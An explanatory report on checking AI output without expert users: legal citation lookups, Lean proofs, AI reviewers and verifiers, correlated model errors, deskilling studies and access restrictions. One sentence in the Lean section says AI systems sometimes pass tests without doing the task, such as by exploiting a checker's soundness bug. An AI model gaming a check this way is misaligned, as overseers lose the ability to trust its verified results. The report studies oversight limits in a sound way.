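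## Checks that do not depend on the user's expertise

Anyone could have caught many of the false citations that reached courts and journals by looking them up. This supports a strong objection to the idea that stronger AI needs more expert users. Software could do the checking instead, or a few experts could review the output before users see it. Somebody would still need the skill, but it wouldn't have to be the user.

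### Looking things up

Hicks, writing for the non-profit Free Law Project, sorts AI's legal mistakes by how they can be caught. The last column of this table adds what each remedy requires of the person checking.

| Mistake | What catches it | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | A free lookup on CourtListener | The citation |
| Real case that doesn't support the point | A careful read of the case | Time and some ability to read legal writing |
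| Case that a court has overturned or set aside | A citator | Usually a paid subscription |
| Weak argument, such as a needless concession | A lawyer familiar with both the client and the dispute | Legal training and knowledge of the case |

Only the last remedy clearly requires a lawyer, but even the first can mislead a beginner. If someone pastes a passage into the lookup page, it looks up only the first citation it finds. A self-represented litigant who pasted in a page with ten citations and got a match would have checked only one of them. Developers can check a whole brief at once through a separate service. Users can also connect CourtListener to several popular AI assistants, which then look up real cases instead of guessing.

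The Free Law Project is also building a free citator and testing it on examples of good and bad law that it compiled with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. If the citator works, the volunteers' judgement will help people who could not assess the law themselves.

How much a user can settle with a lookup depends partly on the public records available. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian decision written on the assumption that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", a free database of judgments from all Canadian courts. The United States has no single equivalent, and its free databases have gaps.

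### What a formal proof settles

In mathematics, software can check the reasoning itself. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in Lean's language, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The proof can rely on nearly 300,000 theorems in a shared library called mathlib.

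Until recently, writing formal proofs was too slow for most research. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by reading.

A month later, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts with results on 372 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

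Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. All three failures came from one mistake, so they are weak evidence of how often the unchecked papers are wrong. But Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign, and the person running it wouldn't have needed to understand the mathematics.

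### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean can't check whether the theorem it has verified is the one the author meant. Xena gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The attempt uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, but Lean accepts it as well-formed.

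Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover that mistake, because no proof would compile. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally restricted the theorem to values of *n* that are both above and below 3, Lean would accept a short proof of it, even though the result would be worthless.

The Lean code that comes with a paper can also cover less than a reader expects. OpenAI's release includes Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary and so doesn't confirm the full proof. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, and it planned to add more.

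A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements easily. The comparison is harder when Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, lacks the necessary definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib. The relevant definitions for a recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the difficult ones carefully. The proof's success is the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would often have made the theorem false.

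Lean itself has also had a soundness bug, which could let it accept an invalid proof. *Automation and Validation* argues that such bugs rarely matter, since an invalid proof would be accepted only if its error happened to exploit an unknown flaw. This argument is less reassuring when an AI writes the proof, because AI systems sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the task. Still, specialists can fix such a bug once for everybody, and an engineer who relies on the theorem doesn't need their skill.

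### A second AI as the checker

Few legal briefs or medical notes can be turned into formal proofs, but an AI reviewer can read any of them. Liu and colleagues tested how well AI reviewers catch bad citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They then added 300 statements, most of them wrong, that older AI models had made about what a case held. They tested the reviewers on 390 of these 1,300 items. GPT-5 worked both from memory and as an agent that could search CourtListener and the web, open opinions and take up to 30 steps per item.

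Recall is the catch rate. Precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that point to real errors. The F1 score combines them as

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and is low if either of them is low. The last column of the table follows from the recall and precision figures.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 | False alarms per 100 errors in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 from memory | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% | 100 |
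| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% | 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% | 20 |

For every 100 errors, the GPT-5 agent missed 16 and raised about 122 false alarms. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than twice as many errors. Someone who fears sanctions for a single bad citation might prefer the GPT-5 agent, while a clerk who screens hundreds of briefs might not have time to check its false alarms.

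False alarms become a bigger problem as drafts improve, so a reviewer that is useful with a weak drafting model could stop being worth using with a strong one. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are wrong, a much larger share than in a typical brief. If only 5 percent were wrong and the reviewers flagged sound citations as often as before, about one in ten of GPT-5's flags and one in three of Claude Code's would point to a real error. These estimates are rough because the reviewers also flag quotations and descriptions.

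Some false alarms are also hard for the user to dismiss. The test included 132 real citations that CourtListener's lookup could not match. GPT-5 flagged 25 percent of them, Claude Code about 11 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, 66 percent. A lawyer with Westlaw could confirm that the cases exist, but a self-represented litigant would probably have to delete a sound citation or risk keeping it.

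The catch rate also depends heavily on the type of error.

| Error | GPT-5 as an agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case misrepresented | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |

The results for wrong pages are poor mostly because of limited access. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text, because the official page numbers for many cases are available only through commercial services. With the right edition, a patient layperson could outperform both systems.

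Misrepresented cases are more worrying because GPT-5 missed about one in six, and these errors are the most likely to change the outcome of a case. In one planted error, members of a parole commission acted under the Eighth Amendment, where the brief had named a District of Columbia statute. Even specialists sometimes disagree about such errors. A senior expert who reviewed 40 of the annotations agreed with the first reviewer on 95 percent, and both considered the rest borderline.

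More computing power could prevent some of the misses. More than a third of those Liu and colleagues analysed occurred because GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit before verifying the citation. The agent also found over ten mistakes lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as misspelled case names and a wrong volume number.

### Shared mistakes

Most of the errors in that benchmark were planted, so it doesn't test the concern of Catalini and colleagues that AI checkers share blind spots with the systems they check. If a drafting model gets 5 outputs in 100 wrong, a checker that catches 80 percent of every kind of error misses one on average. If the checker can't detect three of the five because it shares the drafting model's blind spot, and catches 80 percent of the other two, it misses 3.4 on average.

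Models share many mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more as capability grows, after allowing for agreement by chance. It also found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both missed, although neither company had publicly described a link between them.

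Part of this pattern may come from the tests. As models improve, a growing share of the questions they still get wrong are misleading or have an incorrect official answer. Two models that correctly answer a question whose official answer is wrong will appear to share an error.

A test on Colombian law suggests that asking several models and taking the majority answer is a poor safeguard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse, since weaker models can outvote the best one even when their mistakes are less alike.

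Disagreement among the models could be more useful as a warning. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so all of them can have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6 percent. A user who sought help whenever any model disagreed would avoid nearly all of the errors, but would probably need someone with domain expertise to settle a large share of the questions.

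The problem also appears in forecasting, where there is no text for a checker to consult. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Human forecasters typically show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

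A checker that opens a case has some chance of noticing a mistake that it would have made from memory. In the citation benchmark, GPT-5's recall rose by 26 percentage points when it could search and read opinions. Outside evidence of this kind helps less with omissions, because an opinion can't show that a brief has left out its best argument.

### AI code review

Software teams have a strong incentive to use AI reviewers, since AI already writes much of their code. Teams usually review a proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it into the main version of a program. Benchmarks from 2026 give very different estimates of how many problems AI reviewers find.

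*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned comments by human reviewers into executable tests and found that AI tools found about 40 percent of the same issues. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 584 changes that had introduced defects in real projects. The strongest systems found about a third of the defects, and Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 percent. AI reviewers did best in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which covers 1,800 review tasks from open-source projects and a large company, but they still missed more than 20 percent of the bugs that people had found.

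The choice of bugs probably explains part of the spread. Pereira and colleagues built their test from bug reports, so the defects had already got past any review the project did. An AI reviewer that finds a third of the defects people missed adds a lot to a human review, though it would be a poor replacement for one. The 40 percent figure has the opposite bias, because it excludes problems that a tool found but the human reviewers missed.

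AI reviewers also produce false alarms. Pereira and colleagues' earlier *CR-Bench* (2026) found that reviewers designed to find every hidden problem can bury useful comments among spurious ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports that some agents relied on misleading descriptions of a change. A checker that accepts such a description is little help when whoever made the change has misunderstood the task.

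Records from real projects also give little support for removing human reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examines 3,109 pull requests in projects that use coding agents. Teams merged 68 percent of the pull requests that only people had reviewed and abandoned 22 percent. When only AI had reviewed them, teams merged 45 percent and abandoned 35 percent. This doesn't prove that AI review caused the lower merge rate, since project owners may not bother to review a change they don't want.

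The skill a user needs depends partly on how the AI reports a problem. A user has to be a programmer to judge a vague warning about security. But if the AI writes a test that tries to change one user's profile from another user's account, and the change goes through, even a novice can see that something is wrong. Such tests don't help with bugs the AI never reports.

### Experts who build the checker

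An organisation can also have its experts work on checking software instead of checking each output themselves. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) describes this approach for AI agents that carry out tasks in a web browser, such as booking a table. The verifier first writes a list of success criteria without seeing what the agent did. It then picks the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and compares them with the agent's claims. A separate step checks whether the agent did anything that nobody asked for, such as adding a warranty.

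The verifier agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with one another. It almost never marked a failed task as a success, while two earlier verifiers did so in at least 22 and 45 percent of cases. It used a newer language model than the other two, which may explain some of the improvement.

Expertise mattered in building the verifier. A human expert reached the final design in 32 experiments over three weeks. An AI research agent starting from nothing reached about 70 percent of that design's quality in roughly a day, then levelled off. When the agent started from the expert's best design, it improved on that design. The expert's work then benefited everyone who used the verifier, including people who couldn't have designed one.

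Only the user can make some judgements, whether or not they are an expert. If someone asks an agent to book a table through Resy and it books the same table through OpenTable, only that person knows whether the difference matters.

### Experts who check the material first

A course at a UK university offers some evidence on who benefits when an expert checks AI output before anyone uses it. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort a learner needs to tell good AI output from bad. They expect this burden to be greatest for weaker students, who know less about the subject and so find errors harder to spot.

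In 2024/25, a lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to make podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides for the second half of a first-year economics course. A named teaching assistant checked everything against the slides and readings, and corrected or regenerated whatever was vague or didn't match. The first half of the course had no such material, and neither half had any the year before. Each year had 85 students, and each half of the exam was worth 50 marks.

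| Share of marks below 60% | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| First half, no AI material | 7.1% | 18.8% |
| Second half, checked AI material in 2024/25 | 23.5% | 10.6% |

The share of low marks in the second half fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to the change in the first half. The average gain was 2.34 marks. The weakest fifth of students accounted for about three-quarters of that gain, while the top three-fifths gained almost nothing.

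These results fit the idea that checked material helps the people least able to check it themselves, but they don't establish it. Nearly half of the 24.7 points came from worse results in the first half of the course, possibly because students spent more of their revision time on the half with new material. Nobody received the same material unchecked, so weaker students might have gained as much without the teaching assistant's checks. The average gain is also no longer statistically significant when Dang and Nguyen leave out a few of the lowest-scoring students from the earlier year, though the fall in low marks remains significant.

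Producing and checking the material took about 2.5 hours over five weeks, or 1.8 minutes per student, and would have taken no longer for 300 students. It took so little time only because everyone received the same material. If each of the 85 students had asked a chatbot their own questions, and the teaching assistant had spent five minutes a week checking the answers each student received, the work would have taken about 35 hours.

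The label "AI-generated and academically verified" also affected how students used the material. Several of the 36 students who gave feedback said the label let them stop worrying about invented facts, and one said it made them more critical. Dang and Nguyen warn that such a label could stay in place after the checking becomes careless. Students who relied on the label would then be worse off than students who knew nobody had checked the material.

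### Where expertise is still needed

All these checks compare the output with something else: a database, a formal statement, a court opinion, a test, a list of criteria or a set of lecture slides. They work badly when no available reference shows what the output should contain. Every error type in the citation benchmark concerns something written on the page, so a brief could pass and still contain a concession that loses the case. Missing security requirements and unrealistic assumptions are hard to catch for the same reason. For these errors, someone with domain expertise has to specify what the output should contain.

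The expert who checks an AI's work often doesn't have to be the user. A mathematician can confirm a theorem's statement once, a security engineer can write a test that every later version of a program must pass, and a tutor can check one study guide for a whole class. Advice about one person's situation is much harder to check this way, because the expert has to learn the facts and review each new output. For example, a tenant fighting an eviction may know the facts better than a lawyer does but not know which ones matter legally.

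The tenant doesn't need to become an expert if a lawyer reads the draft before it reaches the court. Without a lawyer, the expertise has to come from the tenant or the AI. Current tests give little evidence that an AI reviewer can reliably spot a harmful concession. A message that all citations have been verified could do harm if the tenant takes it to mean that the argument is sound.

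## Whether using AI erodes the skill needed to check it

Even if a few experts can check AI output for everyone else, people still have to become experts and keep their skills. AI use could reduce the supply of experts if specialists stop practising a skill and lose it, or if beginners rely on AI so heavily that they never acquire it. Bainbridge worried about both problems in plant operators. The second would be harder to notice, because a shortage might not appear until today's specialists retire.

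### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the software was on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

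In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study was observational, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload could explain the decline. He also doubts that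 such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. The workload may have grown by less than this increase, because the extra patients partly replaced people who would have come for screening. But the new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, and statistical adjustment may not have removed that difference.

The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3 percent, also below the earlier 28.4 percent, although that gap could be due to chance. This result doesn't settle the matter, because a change in the patients would lower the rates both with and without AI, and so would a loss of vigilance that the software only partly made up for.

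Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in a letter about the study. Doctors who rely on software to spot growths may give more attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of their 5,013 examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

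| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes falls of up to 24 percent in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate was a 31 percent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. A loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, though the two studies measured slightly different things.

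Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish decline may therefore have been a temporary change in how doctors search, which disappears once they stop using the software. That would be less serious than a lost skill, but it would still matter on a day when the software failed. The Norwegian trial also lasted long enough for the inexperienced doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

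### Programmers learning a new library

The evidence that AI can get in the way of learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who uses it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

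The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked what was wrong with a piece of code and why. This is the skill that someone checking AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is less certain than the overall result. They think the programmers without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

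The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
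| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69 percent on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33 percent, and those who left the checking to the assistant did worst. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The programmers also took the quiz straight after the tasks, and nobody tested them again weeks later.

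Other studies of learners differ in how much harm they found from AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a randomised experiment with 354 people, those who had used AI on fraction problems later did worse without it and were less persistent than those who had not. But in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had practised with an early code generator did about as well a week later as those who had not.

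*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to the rosters of elite international contests. The strongest programmers may use AI to add to their practice, while others use it to avoid practising. However, some users may have turned to AI because they were improving slowly.

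Trainee doctors in another Polish study seemed to benefit from training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In the first 1,000 examinations each did alone and without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent and the others in 30.3 percent. Frequent alerts during training may have taught the AI-trained doctors to look more carefully. But with only three doctors in each group, one unusually good or bad doctor could account for the difference.

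*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why AI's overall effect on skill is unknown. Experiments can measure what people learn, but they are small. Records of everyday use are large, but they mostly show people applying skills they already have. The Claude Code sessions, for example, can't show whether novices are turning into experts.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker experts

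An organisation can also let its experts' skills decline for sensible economic reasons. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation in which people and an automated checker both look for errors. In the model, human skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice and training, and the checker is sometimes unavailable.

The result depends on whether extra human skill prevents fewer errors alongside a good checker than alongside a poor one. If it does, improving the checker makes extra skill less worthwhile. This condition can fail if a tool makes expert interpretation more valuable, for example by raising warnings that only a specialist can assess.

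The table shows a simulated example in which the checker works well for a long time and then fails. The organisation bears the full cost of missed errors and knows that skill will fade.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
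| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over a long run of working and failing periods, the organisation is still safer with the best checker, missing 8.8 percent of errors compared with 15 percent with the worst. But during the failures alone, it misses 41.3 percent with the best checker and 23 percent with the worst. Whether the best checker is the better choice depends on how much damage an error could do during a failure.

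An organisation that does not bear all the harm from its errors has even less reason to maintain skill. If it bears only 30 percent of the harm, it catches 23 percent of errors when the intermediate checker first fails, instead of 50 percent.

The recovery in the last column requires the organisation to notice the failure and start retraining immediately. An outage is easy to notice, but an AI reviewer can also keep approving work while missing a new kind of error, and then nobody has a reason to start retraining. In the economic model of Catalini and colleagues, human experience limits how much people can check. Gan and Gan's result suggests that better tools may lower that limit further.

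### Learning from an AI's mistakes

A less reliable AI might keep its users in better practice at checking its claims. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly by checking the evidence themselves, and that they check more when they think the AI could be wrong.

One example is the claim that a sports drink helps people who don't exercise regularly, when the only trial was on trained athletes. Someone who trusts the AI can copy its verdict that the evidence is insufficient, while someone who doubts it may look at the trial, notice that the participants were the wrong people, and learn to check who was studied when judging other claims. The theory covers cases where the learner then reads a correct explanation from another source, so people may learn much less from an error that nobody explains.

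In Trattner's simulation, simulated people checked 16 percent of claims when the AI was always right and they knew it, and 57 percent when the AI made mistakes and they had been warned. Three months later, working without AI, the second group judged new claims more accurately than the first, typically by 3.6 percentage points. These results follow from the theory's assumptions, not from data on real people.

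If the theory is right, employers could keep people in practice without using a worse AI. They could ask a question that people can't answer by copying the AI's verdict, such as which change to the trial would make the claim acceptable. In the simulation, this raised later accuracy by 5.8 points even though the AI was always right.

Evidence that people learn lasting skills from explained errors is still weak. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people learned which action a robot should choose in different situations. Those who had seen examples with errors did better on a later test than on an immediate one, while those who had only worked through problems did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

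### Fewer jobs for beginners

Expertise could also decline because employers hire fewer people who would have developed it. Most measurements concern software. Lichtenberg's *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (2026) reports that postings for beginner software developers fell 27 percent in four years, while pay for senior developers jumped. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software listings have risen 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment among young developers has fallen 20 percent. Hollingsworth and Forster's *AI tooling replaces entry-level coders* (2026) reports that smaller businesses are taking on some of the graduates that other employers no longer hire.

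We would expect this pattern if AI made experienced checkers more valuable, but it could have other causes. The four-year comparison starts in about 2022, when a boom in technology hiring was ending. *AI Has Caused Entry-Level Employment to Drop, Says Study* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that a Stanford study attributed a 13 percent drop in entry-level employment to AI, though the cause of the drop is harder to establish than the drop itself.

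Employers have so far overestimated how much AI would shrink their workforces. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two McKinsey surveys. In the first, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next, 14 percent said that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. These figures cover all staff, so a company could report no change while replacing junior posts with senior ones.

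The evidence from law and medicine is about how juniors work and train, not hiring numbers. The Law360 Pulse survey found that nearly all summer associates used AI at work, but it doesn't show what they are failing to learn. In medicine, the closest thing to a direct measurement comes from the six Polish trainees.

A fall in junior hiring would take a long time to produce a shortage of experts. Suppose experts work for 30 years after training, and the number of people who complete training each year falls permanently by 20 percent. There would be about 7 percent fewer experts after ten years and 20 percent fewer after 30. Reversing the decline would be just as slow, unless AI also made training faster.

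### Keeping the skill alive

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors regularly work or train with the AI switched off. Nobody has tested whether this prevents a decline in colonoscopy skill, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt it, because the doctors there still did 47 percent of their examinations without the software after it arrived. If their vigilance did fall, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

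Aviation offers more evidence that practice helps maintain skill. Gan and Gan describe a simulator study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted manual landing performance better than total experience did. US rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Such practice may not preserve every skill equally, since pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control better than the thinking skills needed to fly manually, and checking AI output depends mostly on thinking.

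Simulation has taught some specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training has, but the studies that found this did not test whether simulation keeps people good at catching an AI's errors.

In randomised experiments, changing what the AI shows people has helped them keep or improve their skills. Trattner describes one in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In other research, explanations that contrasted the right answer with a likely misconception improved people's later decisions without AI.

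People defer less to an AI when they are asked to decide before seeing its answer, but this may not teach them much. In experiments on judging the nutrients in meals, people who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. People did learn when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation.

Gan and Gan propose that organisations set a minimum amount of unaided checking and regularly test their staff with planted errors. They calculate that a test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases could distinguish a team that catches half of the errors from one that catches 90 percent. The same test would be too small to detect a gradual loss of skill from one period to the next. To detect that, an organisation would need to use larger tests, space them further apart or combine results from many people.

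## Restricting AI use by the user's expertise

If only some people can tell when an AI system is wrong, one response is to let only those people use it, or to require them to check its output before anyone acts on it. Companies, regulators and courts already have some such rules. But the best-known limits on who may use the most powerful models exist to stop deliberate harm, and would make sense even if every user could spot every error.

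### Misuse and mistakes

Restrictions on AI use can guard against misuse, by keeping a capability from people who might want to do harm with it, or against mistakes, by keeping people from acting on wrong output that they failed to recognise. Only restrictions against mistakes follow from the claim that stronger AI needs more expert users. If an AI system never made an error, there would be no point in keeping it from people who can't check its output. It would be even more important to keep it from criminals, though, because its instructions for breaking into a power company's network would always work.

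Expertise also makes honest users safer, but it makes people with bad intentions more dangerous, since a skilled hacker can do more harm than someone who can't program. When a programme to prevent misuse admits professionals, it treats their job as evidence of a legitimate purpose and makes them easier to hold accountable.

Anthropic restricts access this way with its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026 and which share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations vetted through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply. The split began in June with Fable 5, whose safeguards Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as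 a way to stop everyday coders from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology.

Access depends on the type of work as well as on who is applying. Anthropic also lets security teams apply for advanced cyber capabilities on its cheaper models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to let selected biology researchers use the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, announced in February 2026, similarly gives people and companies that verify their identity access to more of a model's security capabilities. Verifying that someone is a security researcher doesn't show that they would notice a subtle mistake in the model's analysis.

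These restrictions also affect people who mean no harm. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively, accepted that they would sometimes block harmless requests, and expected them to trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions. Blocking some harmless requests may be reasonable if it makes attacks harder. A restriction meant to prevent mistakes needs a different justification, because it mostly excludes the people it is supposed to protect.

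### When a professional can check the advice

The closest thing in American law to a restriction meant to prevent mistakes concerns medical software. Since 2016, some software that helps with medical decisions has not counted as a medical device, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it before it goes on sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software is exempt.

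The software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement. It must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

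To meet the last condition, FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language which data the software uses, how the maker developed and tested it, and what information about the patient is missing or uncertain. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. FDA cites automation bias as a reason, and says it gets worse under time pressure. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore avoid device regulation, but a tool that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't.

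Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers always counts as a medical device. So a program that warns about dangerous drug combinations can avoid review if it is for pharmacists, but a version for patients may need it. Not every patient tool goes through a full review, because other FDA policies relax the requirements for some lower-risk software.

These rules treat the user's expertise as a substitute for checking the product in advance. They don't stop patients from using AI, but if the user can't do the checking, the maker and the regulator must do more of it before the product goes on sale. The same applies to a stronger AI system whose reasoning even a doctor can't follow. It would fail the fourth condition, so its maker would have to satisfy the regulator instead of finding more expert doctors.

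The fourth condition has a weakness: it requires only that a professional be able to review the advice. The FDA says some developers may need to test their software with users, but it sets no minimum share of errors that users must catch. In the medical experiments, doctors often had the evidence they needed and followed wrong advice anyway. A well-documented recommendation can still mislead a busy doctor who doesn't open the documentation.

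FDA has also been reducing its own role. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the 6 January version of the guidance, which FDA replaced later that month, as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without prior review. If so, professionals will have to catch more of the errors.

### Competent overseers in the European Union

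The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have relevant expertise. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are running (Agent Liability EU, *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements*). Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*) and give them the support they need.

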